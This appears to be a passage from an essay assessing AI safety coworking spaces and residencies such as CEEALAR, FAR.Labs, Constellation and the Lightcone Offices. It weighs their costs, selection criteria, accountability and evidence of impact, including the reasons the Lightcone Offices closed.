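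FAR.Labs may still have few independent researchers. It opened in March 2023 and had about 30 members, most of them from four organisations, when FAR AI published *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* later that year. FAR AI wanted one to three more organisations and "perhaps a handful" of independent members, and said it gave organisations priority.

Charging members for the running costs makes a hub less dependent on donors, but researchers then need a grant large enough to pay the fee. Researchers can apply for a desk at FAR AI without knowing any experts, but its research grants go only to people nominated by experts with a strong track record.

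### CEEALAR

CEEALAR, formerly the EA (effective altruism) Hotel, began in 2018. It takes people working on AI safety and other global catastrophic risks. The centre houses 15 to 20 residents, who pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room, workspace and vegan food. Some also receive a stipend.

CEEALAR requires no credentials. It asks whether applicants know what they are working on and why, whether they can direct themselves, and whether they will contribute to the community. It also looks for people for whom a stay "unlocks something you couldn't achieve elsewhere", which depends on what they would do without a place. LISA's published criteria did not include this test.

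CEEALAR used to have a more elaborate selection process. For stays of more than 30 days, it interviewed promising applicants, and a committee compared the expected value of each stay with that of giving the same money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. The stay had to be worth at least as much as the donation, or more when rooms were scarce. The value of unfinished research can't be estimated very accurately, but the method at least made the committee consider other uses for the money.

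| Scheme | Who it is for | Cost to the member | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Visiting Fellowship | People already working full time on AI safety | Free, with housing and meals | Six months in any two years |
| Constellation, Founders Residency | Founders with a tested plan | Free | Six months |
| FAR.Labs | Organisations first, but also individuals | Free for four weeks, then a share of running costs | None stated |
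| CEEALAR | Self-directed people, with or without credentials | £0 to £900 a month, with housing and meals | 12 months |

CEEALAR also has the clearest form of accountability. The first stay lasts up to six weeks, and residents then apply for extensions of up to three months at a time. Staff judge each application on progress, contribution to the community and continued fit, so a resident who has done nothing can lose their room. Staff also see residents every day, so they know more about how the work is going than a distant funder would.

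Even this doesn't keep everyone on track. In a discussion with readers of its 2025 appeal, CEEALAR acknowledged that with too little structure "some residents drift without making progress". It planned to add regular check-ins, mentors and a three-month AI safety fellowship. One supporter objected that the field already had plenty of fellowships, and that the centre should accept some slacking in order to give unusual people time. That may be right for a cheap room in Blackpool, but this argument for tolerating weak accountability doesn't show that being around other people keeps residents accountable.

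### What a place costs

A year at CEEALAR may cost little more than a desk elsewhere. Its 2026 budget was £270,000 ($355,000), or about $18,000 for each of 20 residents, including a bed and food. LISA's early budgets in London worked out to $10,000 to $19,000 for a place in an office. In San Francisco, Mox, a coworking space that selects its members, charges $4,000 a month for a four-person office, or $12,000 a year each, if the tenants' work fits its mission. However, London and San Francisco have far more AI safety researchers to meet.

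CEEALAR is financially insecure despite its low costs. In *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, Colbourn reported a funding gap of £330,000 for 2026 and asked urgently for £30,000 because the nineteenth-century building's original roof was at risk of collapse. The appeal describes the gap as about 90% of the budget, but £330,000 is more than the stated budget, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or cover something extra.

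### Surveys and success stories

CEEALAR publishes more numbers about its results than the Berkeley hubs do. By late 2025, it had hosted 66 grantees that year. It reported that a stay raised productivity by 106%, which, if accurate, would mean residents got more than twice as much done as they would have elsewhere.

The figure probably comes from residents' own estimates. Everyone who stays has to complete an exit survey, which is an improvement on LISA's testimonials because unhappy residents have to answer too. But CEEALAR's *End of Stay Report* says that filling it in is one of the most important things residents can do to help the centre thrive, and that their answers help persuade funders. Residents who have just had months of cheap housing might well give generous estimates.

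A resident who would otherwise have had to take a job gains time as well as company. One former guest, who now hosts a French-language podcast on AI safety, told CEEALAR that without it they might still be editing videos for online business courses. Free rent could explain much of that change. Camille Berger, who stayed for a month, credits a quiet workspace and motivated colleagues for her most focused period in a long time, but also says the stay helped because she had little money. A grant would have solved the money problem, and a desk in a good office would have given her the workspace and colleagues.

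Figures on what guests do afterwards are also rough. CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* reports that 80% of alumni survey respondents were working in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety, but people who had left the field were probably less likely to reply. In an earlier answer to a donor, a CEEALAR manager estimated that at least half of the roughly 200 past guests the staff knew something about still worked in the movement's cause areas, and that at least a third of those could not have started or continued without CEEALAR. That implies the stay was decisive for about one guest in six. The manager apologised for the lack of concrete data, so it would be unwise to rely on this estimate.

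Constellation relies more on individual stories. In its 2025 call, it said dozens of people from its programmes had gone on to safety roles at AI companies, research organisations and government institutes, but it didn't say how many people had taken part. The most informative statement comes from Alex Mallen, who told Constellation that without the fellowship he probably wouldn't have got his job at the research organisation Redwood Research, "at least not within the year". Hoagy Cunningham gave a similar estimate for LISA.

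CEEALAR reports that the founders of ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, met there and developed the idea with its support. It says this is plausibly its largest counterfactual impact. If one such success is worth more than dozens of ordinary stays, average productivity is a poor measure of whether a hub is worthwhile.

### Why the Lightcone Offices closed

The people who ran an earlier hub in Berkeley came to doubt that it was doing any good. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021 and closed them in March 2023. By then 500 to 600 people had used them, including guests. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the messages that explained the decision to members.

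Oliver Habryka's main reason concerned the effective altruism and AI safety communities much more than offices. He had assumed that these communities were roughly on track to solve important problems, so helping them do more was valuable. He had begun to doubt this before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, and his doubts grew much stronger afterward. He also thought that people worried about AI had helped found the leading AI companies and had sped up the technology they feared, so a hub that helped such people might do harm.

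This argument only holds if the office made people more productive, since otherwise it couldn't have accelerated anything. It is therefore a reason to be careful about who a hub supports, and only indirectly a reason to doubt that membership helps a researcher. One reader made a similar point, asking why Lightcone couldn't just filter people. Habryka replied that the office was meant to support the whole effective altruism community, and Lightcone couldn't decide by itself who belonged to it.

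Ben Pace's reasons are more worrying for other hubs. He thought members had invested little in one another, and that few new projects had come from collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history. If he was right, sharing an office did little to turn strangers into collaborators. LISA's members, however, described several new partnerships.

Pace based his view on impressions rather than a count, and he could have missed things. Before the closure he interviewed the heads of the three organisations based there and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of "a number of positive effects" he hadn't known about. The interviews made him more hopeful about building something similar in future but didn't change his mind about the office.

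He also found an office hard to improve, because Lightcone had little room to experiment with the culture once it had promised people a place to work. Some MATS participants came for only two and a half months, and Pace would have preferred to meet them at a short workshop and then invest in a few. His alternative was a sort of continuous festival of workshops and retreats, "with perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers". So even while closing a hub, he thought independent researchers might still need one.

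### What users and critics replied

Some users disagreed about the benefits. In a reply to Habryka and Pace, one who had been at the office during MATS wrote that they learned more than three times as fast by talking to other researchers as they had before, with no such people nearby. This is a personal estimate of learning rather than research output, and the programme itself presumably contributed. Still, the user had no obvious reason to flatter an office that was already closing.

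Another reader understood that the tenant organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders. FAR AI, one of the three main tenants, opened FAR.Labs the same month the Lightcone Offices closed. Organisations that had used a shared office for many months evidently wanted another, but individuals without an organisation could not replace theirs as easily.

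People also argued about the cost of the offices, which was $110,000 a month for rent, food and contractors, plus about $75,000 a year in staff time. Some readers mistook the staff figure for a monthly one and got a total of $185,000 a month. The correct total is about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. Habryka later said that more than 100 people had roughly permanent access, so the offices cost at most about $14,000 per person a year. Lightcone paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to because it wanted to open quickly and stay flexible.

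One critic used the mistaken total to argue that the money would do more good as salaries. The critic assumed that 30 people used the office full time and that each would lose a third of their productivity without it, so the office produced ten extra months of work every month, whereas $185,000 could pay for 50 new people in Europe. The correct total would pay for about 31. If 100 people had worked there full time, the office would have produced slightly more work than the salaries. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on guesses about attendance and productivity that can't be settled from Lightcone's published figures.

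Pace doubted the 50 new people would do much useful work. In his experience, people who receive free money make some effort to please the donor but rarely do specific, difficult things. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where good teams and incentives already existed. If he is right, a hub can help people who are already doing well, but it can't by itself provide the direction a researcher working alone may lack.

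### Free desks and status

Lightcone's desks were free, so it had to ration them by something other than price. Pace said that over the last year he had chosen people mostly for their good standing in the community, which could come from major funding or many readers, for instance. Habryka felt pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward socially, gave in to it, and later thought this was "probably a terrible mistake". He also worried that the office had strengthened a social hierarchy and left people anxious about whether they were in the inner circle.

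A hub can thus make isolation worse for the people it turns away, especially in a city where most of their peers get in. LISA's "cultural fit" test carries the same risk. One researcher who had used the Lightcone Offices almost from the start suggested charging for desks, even at a heavily subsidised rate, so that the operators would have to refuse fewer people. Lightcone now charges for most things at Lighthaven, its later venue in Berkeley, which mainly hosts programmes. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, work there permanently. Fees reduce the need to turn people away, but they exclude those who can't afford them.

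Putting a whole field in one place may also affect how its members think. Constellation compares Berkeley's role in AI safety to Silicon Valley's in technology, arguing that organisations close to each other find staff and funders more easily and that people pick up unwritten knowledge. But many researchers had told Habryka that they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from its community. He blamed a strong but ambiguous status hierarchy, which pushed people to adopt certain views. He didn't know whether those who left did better work. If they did, an independent researcher might gain more from a few months at a hub than from a permanent desk, provided they didn't have to go back to working alone at home.
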